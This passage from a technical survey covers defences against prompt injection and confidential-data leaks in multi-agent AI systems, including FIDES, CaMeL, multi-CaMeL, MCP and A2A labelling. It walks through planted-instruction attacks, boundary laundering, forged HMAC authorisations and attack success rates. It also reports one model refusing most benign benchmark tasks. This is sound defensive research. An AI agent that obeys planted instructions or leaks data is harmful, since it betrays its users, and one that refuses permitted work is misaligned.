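| Basic, one context label and policy | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 44.4% |
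| FIDES with policy | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |

FIDES recovers a good part of the task completions lost to the policy, but an agent with FIDES still has a completion rate 23 percentage points below that of an undefended one. The paper's reported loss of only 6.3% was measured with the policy switched off. Some of the failures are intentional, because several bank tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. Others come from the model's mistakes with variables, which should become rarer as models improve. With GPT-4o, the agent with FIDES completed only 50.0% of tasks on average.

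The test provides much better evidence about prompt injection than about confidentiality. FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, and the researchers left out the mechanism that forces the isolated model to answer in a fixed form. They also marked a field as untrusted whenever one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a company would not know which fields its attackers would use. Cai and colleagues later compared FIDES with NeuroTaint, their system for analyzing logs.

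The policy in the test was also looser than the two rules in the table above. It allowed any email that passed either rule, and its trust rule checked the tool call but ignored the arguments. As written, this policy would let Ana's leak through. FIDES would keep Delta's email in a variable, so the decision to call the email tool would count as trusted, and the policy would allow the email even though Delta may not read the draft. If Delta had planted a line asking for the latest sales figures, the isolated model might obey it, and the policy would still allow the email. A trust rule that includes the arguments would block the email in both cases. A company that adopts robust declassification should therefore check what influenced both the content of a message and the decision to send it.

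### Why labels spread too far

In an ordinary program, the code shows which inputs can affect a result, but any part of a language model's prompt may influence any part of its output. When a prompt combines several sources, a cautious system therefore has to give the output all their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the propagation of labels through language models an open problem.

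Recent systems still make this assumption. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that joins the labels of a command's inputs, including files and network connections, into one label for the whole shell. This causes over-tainting, in which restrictive labels spread to so much data that the system blocks harmless actions. Over-tainting gets worse as agents pass work along, because each join can only remove readers. If the writer agent saves notes on its draft to Delta, only Ana may read the notes or anything another agent writes from them next month.

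*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) can be used to estimate how many of these labels are unnecessary. It studied language-model calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, where a family is a repository and its copies. The researchers filled in plausible inputs, ran the calls, and had three other language models judge whether each input visibly affected the output. The judges found no visible effect for between 12% and 14% of the inputs. Even a perfect method would therefore remove only about one label in seven at each call in programs like these. Long agent conversations probably contain more irrelevant material.

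### Keeping the labels narrow

The safest remedy is to keep data in separate variables with separate labels, as FIDES does. *SPA* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that keep data from one request to the next. It writes a plan first and then computes a label for each step. If a step uses the variables *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, its label is

*pc* ⊔ label(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*x*ₙ).

Here *pc* is the label of whatever determined that the step would run. It comes from Fenton's idea, described by Denning, of having the machine label its own position in the program. A step inside "if sales exceed 4,000" inherits the restrictions on the sales file even if the step never uses the sales figure.

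Separate variables do not weaken the guarantee, since each step still takes on every label that could matter. They keep the restrictions on the sales file from spreading to the rest of Ana's work, but they don't help with a step that needs both the file and the email. The other remedies try to narrow the label of a single model call, and each makes the guarantee less certain.

In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues propose keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. As Costa and colleagues describe the method, the system finds a smaller set of inputs that leads to a similar response, then generates the response again from those inputs alone. If the writer agent can answer Delta equally well without the sales file, the new draft has the label {Ana, Delta} and may be sent. If the answer needs the file's estimate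 of 4,500 sets of parts, the file and its label stay. In tests with an agent, the method gave better labels in over 85% of cases than asking the model to predict the label.

Generating the response again without the file ensures that the second draft cannot copy from it. Removing the file's label from the first draft would not ensure this. A small gap remains because the system read the file when it decided to leave it out, so the decision itself could reveal something about the file. This is an implicit flow, which noninterference forbids but explicit secrecy allows.

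Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, instead measure how strongly each passage influences the output. GIF stands for Geometric Information Flow. It takes the numbers that represent a passage inside the model, changes them slightly at random, and asks how much the next token reveals about the change. If *U* is the change and *Y* the next token, the flow is their mutual information, *I*(*U*; *Y*), which is zero exactly when the token reveals nothing. The exact value is too expensive to compute, so GIF uses

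½ log det(*I* + *τM*),

where *I* is the identity matrix, *τ* is the variance of the change, and the matrix *M* describes how much a change in each direction shifts the probabilities of the next token. In one example, an instruction planted in a CV gets the agent to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to that instruction and 27 to the employer's actual criteria.

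Štorek and colleagues prove that the true flow exceeds this formula's value by at most an error that becomes negligible as *τ* shrinks. This guarantee is local, so it covers only tiny changes around one particular prompt, not a quite different number in the sales file. For example, an agent asked whether the company sold more than 4,000 pumps answers yes with near certainty if the file contains 4,100, and a slight change to the input barely affects that answer. GIF would therefore measure almost no flow, although the file completely determines the answer.

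Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen with any method that relies on the model's sensitivity to small changes. Removing the passage and checking whether the output changes is also unreliable, because the same fact may appear twice in the prompt. On the 20% of outputs where the models were most confident, GIF's AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.75, depending on the model and the version of GIF. This matters for agents because many of their outputs are short decisions made with high confidence.

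GIF is more useful for finding evidence than for removing labels. Štorek and colleagues used it to select the three most influential passages behind each action, then had Qwen 3 8B, a small language model, judge them. On two prompt-injection benchmarks, the small model performed as well as GPT-5.5 reading the entire record, at less than one eightieth of the cost. GIF seems weaker on leaks. Using its rankings alone to separate harmful runs from harmless ones gave an AUROC of 0.91 and 0.92 on the injection benchmarks but only 0.75 on AgentDAM, a benchmark of privacy leaks.

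Sightline, Xu and colleagues' own tool, accepts a known error rate instead of certainty. It measures how strongly the model attended to each input while writing the output. Since models also attend to text that they don't use, a classifier trained on labelled examples turns these measurements into a score. To set the threshold, the researchers take one real flow from each of about 1,000 families of repositories and use the tenth-lowest score. Any input that scores below the threshold loses its label. If new calls resemble those used to set the threshold, the chance of missing a real flow is at most 1%. At this setting, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, compared with 12% or less for GIF.

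That error rate is an average over ordinary calls. The guarantee does not cover text unlike the examples, which an attacker can write, although no attack got past the trust rule when Xu and colleagues tested it with an agent. Errors also accumulate over a chain of agents, because a label lost at one handoff is missing from everything derived afterwards. If each call had an independent 1% chance of losing a label, the label would be lost somewhere in a chain of 20 calls about 18% of the time.

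## Capability designs that separate instructions from data at each handoff

Labels can stop a forbidden email just before an agent sends it. Capability designs also act earlier, when an outsider's text could become an agent's instructions. An agent that follows those instructions may use its own permissions to do what the outsider wants. Security researchers knew about this problem, called the confused deputy problem, long before language models.

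### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system folder, so the operating system let it write there. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, as the output file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

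The compiler had two sources of authority, the user's permissions and its own, and could not specify which one to use for a particular file. Tymshare's engineers tried adding conditions to the rule for opening files, but each new permission made some secure program insecure and each new restriction broke a working one. The last version of the rule that Hardy wrote down had fourteen logical operators.

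Ana's mail agent is a deputy in this sense. It has her permission to send email, and it works from text that Delta partly wrote.

Hardy's solution was capabilities. In classical security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this property "no designation without authority". Ordinary file names and email addresses lack it, since anyone can type the name of a file they aren't allowed to open. Capabilities also limit delegation, because a program can pass on only the capabilities it holds, and only to programs it can already reach.

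An engineer could apply this idea to Ana's system by replacing the mail agent's general email tool with a capability to write only to Delta. If Delta then planted a request to send the sales file to another address, the mail agent could not send it. But the sales figure in the draft would still reach Delta, because writing to Delta is the mail agent's job.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves that this gap is general. Classical capabilities stop an attacker who has to supply the reference to the target, as in the compiler case, but not one who influences what a deputy writes to a target it can already reach. Capabilities would be sufficient only under restrictions that hardly any useful program could meet. In the paper's model, tracking the origin of every value, including influence through the program's branches,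 stops all confused deputy attacks. The model covers unauthorised changes to data, not leaks, but Ana's case has the same structure.

One could also remove tools during a run. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with a reference version that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an injection reveals nothing that the attacker could not have learned from the reference version. Dongol proves that an agent is secure in this sense if, when it first reads untrusted content, it permanently loses every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that when the model obeys an injection does not depend on the secrets. Removing the email tool wouldn't work for Ana, because her agents have to read Delta's email before they can answer it, so they need to keep the tool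 and restrict what goes into it.

### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A capability in CaMeL is metadata on a value that records where the value came from and who may read it. A policy uses this metadata to decide whether a tool may receive the value. Holding the value grants no rights, so CaMeL's capabilities are closer to Denning's labels than to the references Hardy calls capabilities.

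CaMeL builds on the design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). In that design, much as in FIDES, a planning model calls the tools, while an isolated model reads the untrusted content and stores its answers in variables that the planning model cannot read.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the CaMeL paper with finding a remaining gap in this separation. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a colleague a document, and the isolated model has to extract the colleague's address from some meeting notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can plant an instruction to return a different address. The assistant will then follow the correct plan but send the document to the wrong recipient.

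CaMeL closes this opening by tracking the data as well. If a single CaMeL agent handled Ana's request, the planning model would read the request and the descriptions of the tools, then write a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email = read_latest_email(sender="Delta")
sales = read_file("sales")
draft = isolated_model("Reply to this email, using this file.",
                       email, sales)
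send_email(recipient="Delta", body=draft)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program.

1. It records the origin and the allowed readers of the email and the sales file.
2. It passes both to the isolated model and stores the answer as the draft, which only Ana may read because the restrictions on both sources apply.
3. Before it calls the email tool, it runs a policy. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, a policy is a Python function that receives the tool call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns a decision to allow or deny, with a reason.
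4. A policy that requires every recipient to be an allowed reader denies this call. The system can then ask Ana whether to send the draft anyway.

The isolated model's task is easier than the planning model's, so it can be smaller and may even run on the company's own computers. Willison points out that the provider of the planning model then never sees the sales file.

Even without a policy, Delta's email cannot add a line to the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this protection control-flow integrity, a term from older work on stopping attackers from diverting a running program. They define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the results of earlier steps. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data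 may still select one of the plan's existing branches, and they call this branch steering.

Preventing leaks requires both the metadata and the policy. In computer-checked proofs, Dongol found that a simple dual-model agent leaks when its data carries no tags. With tags like CaMeL's, the agent is secure whatever answer an injection produces, as long as the attacker cannot see which requests the system refuses. But the tagged agent also refuses to send the honest reply. This is the over-tainting problem again, so someone will often have to approve a harmless email.

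Willison worries that people who are often asked for approval will start agreeing to everything, and is uneasy about any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies. Approval can also be too broad. In one of the agents that Dongol studied, the user's approval allowed the next use of the email tool with any content, so an injected call could use up that approval by sending private data. Ana should therefore approve the exact text and recipient.

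CaMeL checks a policy when the program reaches the tool call, and by then the agent may have done a lot of work. CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states, marks each with the tools called and the origins of their arguments, and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as one against sending direct messages to untrusted recipients. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of the path and tries to repair the plan. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, still have to be checked when the program runs.

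*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make plans hard to analyze in advance. CaMeLoT relies on a restricted form of Python and accounts for any number of loop iterations. This keeps the analysis manageable but can lead it to reject safe plans.

### How secure agents can form an insecure system

Each CaMeL agent treats its user's instruction as trusted. When an orchestrator calls another agent, the orchestrator is that agent's user, and the instruction it sends may contain text from an email or a database. Untrusted data can therefore become a trusted instruction by passing from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

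The researchers demonstrated it with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and no data-flow policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

| Agent | What its planning model read | Change to its program |
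|---|---|---|
| Database agent | A request for the applicants' records | None |
| Orchestrator | The user's request | None |
| Notification agent | An instruction that included the summary of the records | An extra step that emailed the records outside |

The database agent and the orchestrator each stored the records in a variable, so neither planning model saw the planted instruction. But the orchestrator's program then joined the summary to the words "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" and passed the whole text to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated all of it as the user's request and wrote a program to carry it out.

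The handoff also erased the record of where the data came from. In the published example, the notification agent's planning model copied the applicants' details into its program as ordinary text, so they carried no restriction that a policy about who may read the database could enforce. Adding policies to each agent separately would therefore probably not have prevented the leak.

Ana's system has the same weakness if the orchestrator pastes the draft reply into its instruction to the mail agent to send it. If the draft repeats a line that Delta planted, the mail agent may also carry out that line, even though the inbox agent, the writer agent and the orchestrator all followed their plans.

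Running CaMeL in each agent stops some attacks. In the OMNI-LEAK attack, text in a public table leads the database agent to read a private one. A CaMeL database agent writes its program before it reads the public table, so that text cannot add a query for the private table. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran this attack five times against CaMeL agents, and it never succeeded. Five runs alone are weak evidence, but the result follows from the design.

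### The claim and its proof

Peters-Gill and colleagues also ask how common this weakness is in principle. They consider systems whose agents form a tree. The user talks only to the top agent, and every other agent has exactly one parent, which calls it like a tool and acts as its user. They claim that any such system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually.

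The proof assumes that the agents can follow a reasonable range of instructions. For this assumption, a subagent counts as one of its parent's tools.

- For any tool that an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
- For any two tools that an agent has, some instruction makes it call one and then call the other with arguments that depend on the first result. The two may be the same tool, and the instruction can specify the arguments of the first call.

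Let *A* be an agent with a tool that returns untrusted data. The system has at least two agents, so *A* has a child or a parent.

If *A* has a child, some instruction makes *A* call the tool and then give the child an instruction that depends on the result, so the child's plan depends on untrusted data.

If *A* has a parent, some instruction makes the parent ask *A* for the tool's result and then call *A* again with an instruction that depends on that result. In the second call, *A*'s own plan depends on untrusted data. For example, the orchestrator might ask the inbox agent for Delta's email and then send the agent a follow-up request that quotes it, so that the agent receives the email as part of an instruction for the first time.

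The assumption is mild, since a useful orchestrator does pass results from one agent to another. But the claim is only that at least one request will expose the system. It also doesn't show that an attacker can find text that the next planning model will obey. It does mean that making each agent stricter can't fix the problem if the handoffs stay as they are.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

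Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' remedy, changes the handoff so that untrusted data can no longer enter the instruction. A parent calls a child with two arguments, a message containing the instruction in ordinary language and a set of variables containing the data. The child's planning model reads the message but receives only the variables' names. The program it writes can fetch a variable while running and pass the contents to a tool or to the isolated model.

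The parent's planning model receives instructions to put anything it got from a tool into the variables, but the defence does not depend on its cooperation. The interpreter enforces two rules:

- Instruction-channel integrity: the message to a child must not depend on the output of any tool.
- Cross-agent provenance preservation: data in the variables keeps its capabilities and its record of origin when it moves to another agent.

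The rule about messages is enough for control-flow integrity. The top agent's plan depends only on the user's request, so every message in it does too. Each child writes its plan from such a message, and the same reasoning applies to its own children. Replacing every call to a child with the child's plan therefore gives a single plan for the whole system that depends only on trusted information. The rule about provenance lets a data-flow policy work across agents, since the agent that makes the final tool call can still see the original source's restrictions.

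For Ana's request, the orchestrator's program might look like this:

```
email = inbox_agent(message="Return Delta's latest email.",
                    variables={})
sales = records_agent(message="Return last quarter's sales file.",
                      variables={})
draft = writer_agent(message="Reply to the email, using the file.",
                     variables={"email": email, "file": sales})
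mail_agent(message="Send the text in 'body' to Delta.",
           variables={"body": draft})
```

The mail agent's planning model receives only the last message, so a line in the draft cannot make it write to anyone else. If the orchestrator tried to put the draft into the message, the interpreter would block the call.

However, the writer agent's isolated model still reads Delta's email, so it may include the sales figure in the draft, either by obeying a planted request or by mistake. The mail agent will then send the draft to Delta as planned. Control-flow integrity doesn't cover either case, because every tool call was in the plan. To stop these leaks, the system needs a policy requiring every recipient to be an allowed reader. The table compares three ways to run Ana's system, assuming that the interpreter tracks the data correctly.

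| What happens | CaMeL in each agent, no policy | Multi-CaMeL, no policy | Multi-CaMeL with the reader policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted line tells the mail agent to copy the draft to another address | May succeed | Prevented | Prevented |
| A planted line gets the sales figure into the reply to Delta | May succeed | May succeed | Prevented |
| The writer agent includes the figure by mistake | Leaks | Leaks | Prevented |
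| The writer agent reads the file but writes only "Thank you, we will answer next week" | Sent | Sent | Blocked unless Ana approves |

In the last column, the draft reaches the mail agent with Ana as its only allowed reader, and the interpreter blocks the call to the email tool. Without the provenance rule, the mail agent would receive the same draft with no restrictions. The assumption about the interpreter also matters because *The LLMbda Calculus* describes dependencies that CaMeL's interpreter misses, and multi-CaMeL inherits this fault.

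### MultiAgentDojo

Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo by dividing the tools in each AgentDojo workplace among two to four subagents under an orchestrator. The bank, for example, has one agent for payments, one for files and one for account details. They ran the 949 attacked cases on five models and again used no data-flow policies.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
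|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from running CaMeL in each agent. The average of 0.2% corresponds to about nine successes in 4,745 attacked runs, so the benchmark can barely measure what multi-CaMeL adds. A score of zero in 949 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. The better evidence for multi-CaMeL is that all the remaining successes involved boundary laundering, which its message rule is designed to prevent.

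The attacks were the benchmark's standard ones, not adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew that an orchestrator pasted emails into its instructions could target that handoff, and running CaMeL in each agent might then fail much more often than 0.2% of the time. GPT-5.5's score of zero without CaMeL is likewise weak evidence of how it would do against stronger attacks.

### The cost in completed tasks

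The researchers measured the loss in task completion on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator delegates questions about industrial equipment to four specialised subagents and a language model judges the result. They removed 29 of the 141 tasks because the necessary data did not exist. The table shows the share of the remaining 112 that the agents completed.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
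|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

On average, CaMeL in each agent lowered performance by 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The additional effect of multi-CaMeL varied by model. GPT-4.1 lost a further 16 points, while Flash-Lite gained 6, probably by chance. The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost less than one further point.

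The drawbacks come mainly from having to write the program before seeing any results. The planning model has to predict the form of each result and include a branch for everything that could go wrong. To make this feasible, the researchers added a full description of each tool's output. Some tasks still failed because they needed another step that became clear only after a result came back. An ordinary agent would take that step. In other cases, a subagent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, which the parent's program used without checking.

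Stronger models write better programs and anticipate more of these situations, which is probably why they tend to lose less. The pattern is not perfect, since Fable 5 lost 20.5 points in total and GPT-5.5 lost only 8.

The losses were larger on MultiAgentDojo's ordinary tasks. GPT-4.1 completed 78.4% without CaMeL, 38.1% with CaMeL in each agent and 24.7% with multi-CaMeL. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 76.3% to 42.3% and then to 26.8%. The attacks succeeded most often against these two models, and multi-CaMeL reduced the number of tasks they completed by about two thirds. GPT-5.5 fell from 86.6% to 66.0% with multi-CaMeL. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks in the tests without an attack, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark. On the other 45, it fell from 91.1% to 84.4% with CaMeL in each agent, and multi-CaMeL caused no further loss.

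Some tasks counted as completed may also be less useful than they appear. In one, the user asks the system to read two people's websites and send each person feedback. With CaMeL in each agent, the orchestrator pasted the website's text into the Slack agent's instruction, and the Slack agent followed an instruction planted in it. With multi-CaMeL, the attack failed and both people received their feedback, and Peters-Gill and colleagues count the task as completed. But the orchestrator's planning model could not see the websites, and it had written the feedback into the program beforehand, praising a "clean design and user-friendly interface".

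### What the results leave open

All of these experiments ran without data-flow policies, so they measured protection of the control flow, not full protection against leaks. The 0.0% score means that no planted instruction achieved its goal in this benchmark. It does not show that private data would stay out of a message already in the plan, and it does not cover accidental leaks like Ana's.

Peters-Gill and colleagues left the policies out partly because the results would have depended on which ones they chose. Multi-CaMeL is supposed to support policies, but how much they would reduce its performance is unknown, and the reduction could be substantial. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that switching on the policies halved the original CaMeL's task success on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

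The guarantee also applies only when the agents form a tree, with each agent called by at most one other. If two orchestrators shared one mail agent, a designer could treat each call as a fresh conversation with a new trusted user. But if the mail agent remembered earlier calls, it might plan work for one orchestrator with untrusted text from the other in its memory. Agents that message each other as equals or work through a shared queue are harder to protect, because there may be no top agent whose request determines the plan.

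Shared memory causes a similar problem even in Ana's small system. If the writer agent saves notes on Delta's email and another agent later reads them as part of its instructions, the notes have reached that agent without passing through a call that multi-CaMeL checks.

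## Carrying labels through messages, memory, files and processes

Multi-CaMeL keeps labels attached to data because its own interpreter carries every variable from one agent to the next. In many companies, Ana's four agents would be separate programs, perhaps from different suppliers, that exchange messages and share a memory and a folder. The label then has to travel with the data through each channel, and the receiving software has to act on the label.

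The protection fails if the label is lost or if nothing checks it. If the records agent sends the sales figures as plain text, the writer agent receives them without the rule that only Ana and Ben may read them. If the rule arrives but the mail agent's software doesn't compare the permitted readers with the email's recipients, the email still goes to Delta. Every copy also needs the label, because labelling the writer agent's message doesn't help if the mail agent can open an unlabelled copy of the draft in the shared folder.

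### Labels in tool calls

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for messages between an agent's software and the servers that provide tools. A 2026 Microsoft prototype carries labels in the metadata field of MCP messages.

1. When a server lists its tools, it can attach a policy to each one.
2. When a tool returns a result, the server attaches labels, either to the whole result or to parts of it.
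3. The client joins these labels with those of the conversation and attaches the outcome to the next tool call.
4. Before the tool runs, the policy program checks the call and its labels.

The policy program can request more information from the server before it runs a check. For a message to a group chat, it fetches the current list of members, so the check covers anyone who joined recently.

GitHub's server, which gives agents access to code and bug reports, already supplies simple labels. It marks everything from a public repository as public and untrusted, and files and bug reports from a private one as private and trusted. Treating private content as trusted is a simplification, since an employee can paste a stranger's text into a private repository.

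For servers without labels, Microsoft offers a gateway that sits between client and server and adds them. An engineer has to describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that works out their labels, and write or choose a policy. It takes less work to rely on the hints that MCP servers can already give about their tools. A client could let a tool run freely if it only reads data and contacts nobody outside, allow a web search only when the query is public, and ask a person before running anything destructive. This works only if the hints are accurate.

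Support for labels is still limited. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, offers them only as an experimental option and so far enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's server. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has a module that hides untrusted results in variables, as FIDES does, and checks each call. The gateway handles only some of the tools in Microsoft's own email and chat servers. The label format is a proposal that the developers of MCP have not yet agreed on.

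A client that doesn't recognise the labels ignores them and keeps working. This makes adoption easier, but one old client in Ana's system could remove the protection without anyone noticing.

### Labels that an agent cannot change

The receiver of a labelled call has to trust the sender's software to report the labels correctly, but a compromised agent might misreport them. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) instead give this job to a trusted software layer that every tool call passes through.

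Their method, decode-time provenance binding, addresses instructions hidden in images. Suppose the logo in Delta's email signature contains hidden text. A scanner that checks the email's words finds nothing, because the text appears only when one of Ana's agents runs a tool that extracts it. The layer therefore labels the output of every such decoding tool as untrusted when the tool runs, without judging whether the text is harmful.

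The layer signs the label with a secret key that no agent has. It also keeps a ledger of what each value came from and which untrusted values have entered each agent's context. The agents receive only reference numbers. Before a critical call, such as sending an email, the layer checks the history in its ledger and blocks the call if it finds anything untrusted.

The researchers removed the signature and the ledger in turn to see what each contributes.

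| What a compromised agent does | Signature only | Ledger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a label to "trusted" on its way to a remote checker that cannot see the ledger | Blocked | Leaks | Blocked |
| Presents a genuine "trusted" label that belongs to an unrelated value | Leaks | Blocked | Blocked |

In another test, agent A decoded a hidden instruction and passed it to agent B. When the message went through the layer, B's context inherited the untrusted label and the layer blocked B's critical call. If A rewords the instruction and sends it by a route outside the layer, the ledger has no record of it, so the method offers no protection.

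Without a defence, all 24 attacks in the main test extracted the planted secrets. A keyword scanner let 15 through, and the labels let none through. The labels' result mostly confirms that the code follows the design, since the layer blocks any critical call that follows a decode. That rule also stopped a third of the legitimate tasks until Yocam and colleagues added a logged procedure for clearing a particular piece of decoded text.

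The method would need two changes to protect Ana. As published, it marks a tool's output as trusted unless the tool is on its list of decoders, so an engineer would have to add the tool that reads Delta's email to that list. The labels would also have to record who may read the data. They now record only whether it is trusted, so an accidental leak of the sales figure wouldn't be caught.

Another weakness is that the signature is an HMAC, which uses the same key to create and verify signatures. Any remote checker that can verify a label can therefore also forge one.

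### What A2A leaves out

An experiment on the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol shows the consequences of sharing such a key. Independently built agents use A2A to exchange messages and delegate tasks, and each handoff is a new request. If the orchestrator calls the writer agent and the writer agent calls the mail agent, the mail agent can authenticate the writer agent but can't tell from that what the orchestrator or Ana permitted.

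An agent can also sign its agent card, the description of itself that it publishes to others. But *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that A2A defines no fields for protecting the integrity of messages or of the files and results they carry. A signed card may identify the agent that Ana's system is dealing with, but it doesn't show where the text in a message came from or who may read it.

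*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tries to add the missing permissions. It simulates a medical claim that passes from a client to a patient's agent, then to a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent. Each request carries the sender's signature and a separate record of the original authorisation, including the maximum amount and the agents the claim should pass through.

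The receiving agents rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including altered amounts, false senders and repeated requests. In the remaining attack, which was part of a test of one component, the researchers changed the record of one handoff to add permission to approve the payment. The check accepted the altered record because it compared the sequence of agents but not their permissions.

In a second experiment, the hospital's agent was dishonest. Like the other agents, it held the shared key that protected the authorisation record. It raised the maximum from €120 to €9,000 and computed a new HMAC, and the altered record passed every check. The HMAC proved only that somebody with the key had produced the record. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's own signature throughout the chain, or using permissions that each agent can narrow but not widen.

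Reader labels would have the same problem. If all of Ana's agents shared one key, a compromised writer agent could add Delta to the readers of the sales file and sign the change. Public-key signatures, where only the signer holds the private key, would prevent this.

### Signing the wrong list

Even an unforgeable signature preserves only what was present at signing. Chen and colleagues studied this with handoffs that carry a user's requirements. An orchestrator copied each requirement from the request, together with a condition that a program could check. Ordinary code signed the list and later compared the agents' final decision with it.

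With the small model Qwen3-8B, signed lists cut the share of attacked runs that ended in a decision violating a requirement from 69.4% to 9.0%. When an attacker altered the list on its way between agents, 79.2% of runs with an unsigned list led to a violation, compared with none with a signed list.

The researchers then placed one malicious line where the orchestrator would read it before making the list. Violations rose with all three models in the main study.

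| Model | Violations with signed lists, no attack on the list | After one malicious line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In all of these violations under attack, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. Some requirements also went missing without an attacker. With gpt-oss-20b, signed lists led to violations in 11.1% of unattacked runs, compared with 2.8% for an ordinary structured handoff. The researchers did not test whether this difference was statistically significant. All three models are small, and a stronger one might copy requirements more reliably.

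A set of checks before signing stopped all the injected violations but refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model. The checks' word lists came from the same attack templates, so the checks would probably stop a smaller share of new attacks.

If Ana asks for a reply that doesn't mention sales and the orchestrator leaves out that condition, every later agent will receive an authentic copy of an incomplete request. A reader label avoids this risk if the file server attaches it from the file's permissions, without using a model.

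### Labels that a model merely reads

An apparently simpler option is to write "confidential" at the top of the sales file and rely on the agents to respect it. Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, tested how such headings affect models. In each trial, a model received a customer record through MCP and chose whether to send a message to an outside agent through A2A. The record had a confidential heading, no heading, or the heading "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE", and was otherwise the same. The model also had instructions not to send sensitive content without authorisation.

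The table shows in how many of 40 trials the message contained a private value word for word.

| Model | Confidential heading | No heading | Public heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The public heading changed Claude's behavior a lot, mostly by getting it to send a message at all. It is unclear whether the confidential heading helps, because the models rarely released anything without it. The counts also miss paraphrases, and the 40 trials in each cell reuse the same ten records.

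The results still show why a heading is a poor security label. Its effect depends on the model, and anyone who can edit the record can write or change it. A policy program that takes its labels from the file server would still block the email to Delta if someone changed the heading in the sales file to "public".

### One label per session or per memory

Shared memory makes labels last longer than a single job. The simplest approach is to join the labels of everything an agent read in a session and attach the result to everything it saves from that session. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an operating system design for agents, argues that this makes most memory unusable and proposes a separate label for each item.

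Suppose Ana's agents save three notes after answering Delta, and only employees can edit the sales file.

| Note | Source | Label if the session has one label | Label of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana likes short replies | Ana's request | Untrusted, only Ana may read it | Trusted, public |
| The company will need about 4,500 sets of parts | Sales file | Untrusted, only Ana may read it | Trusted, Ana and Ben may read it |
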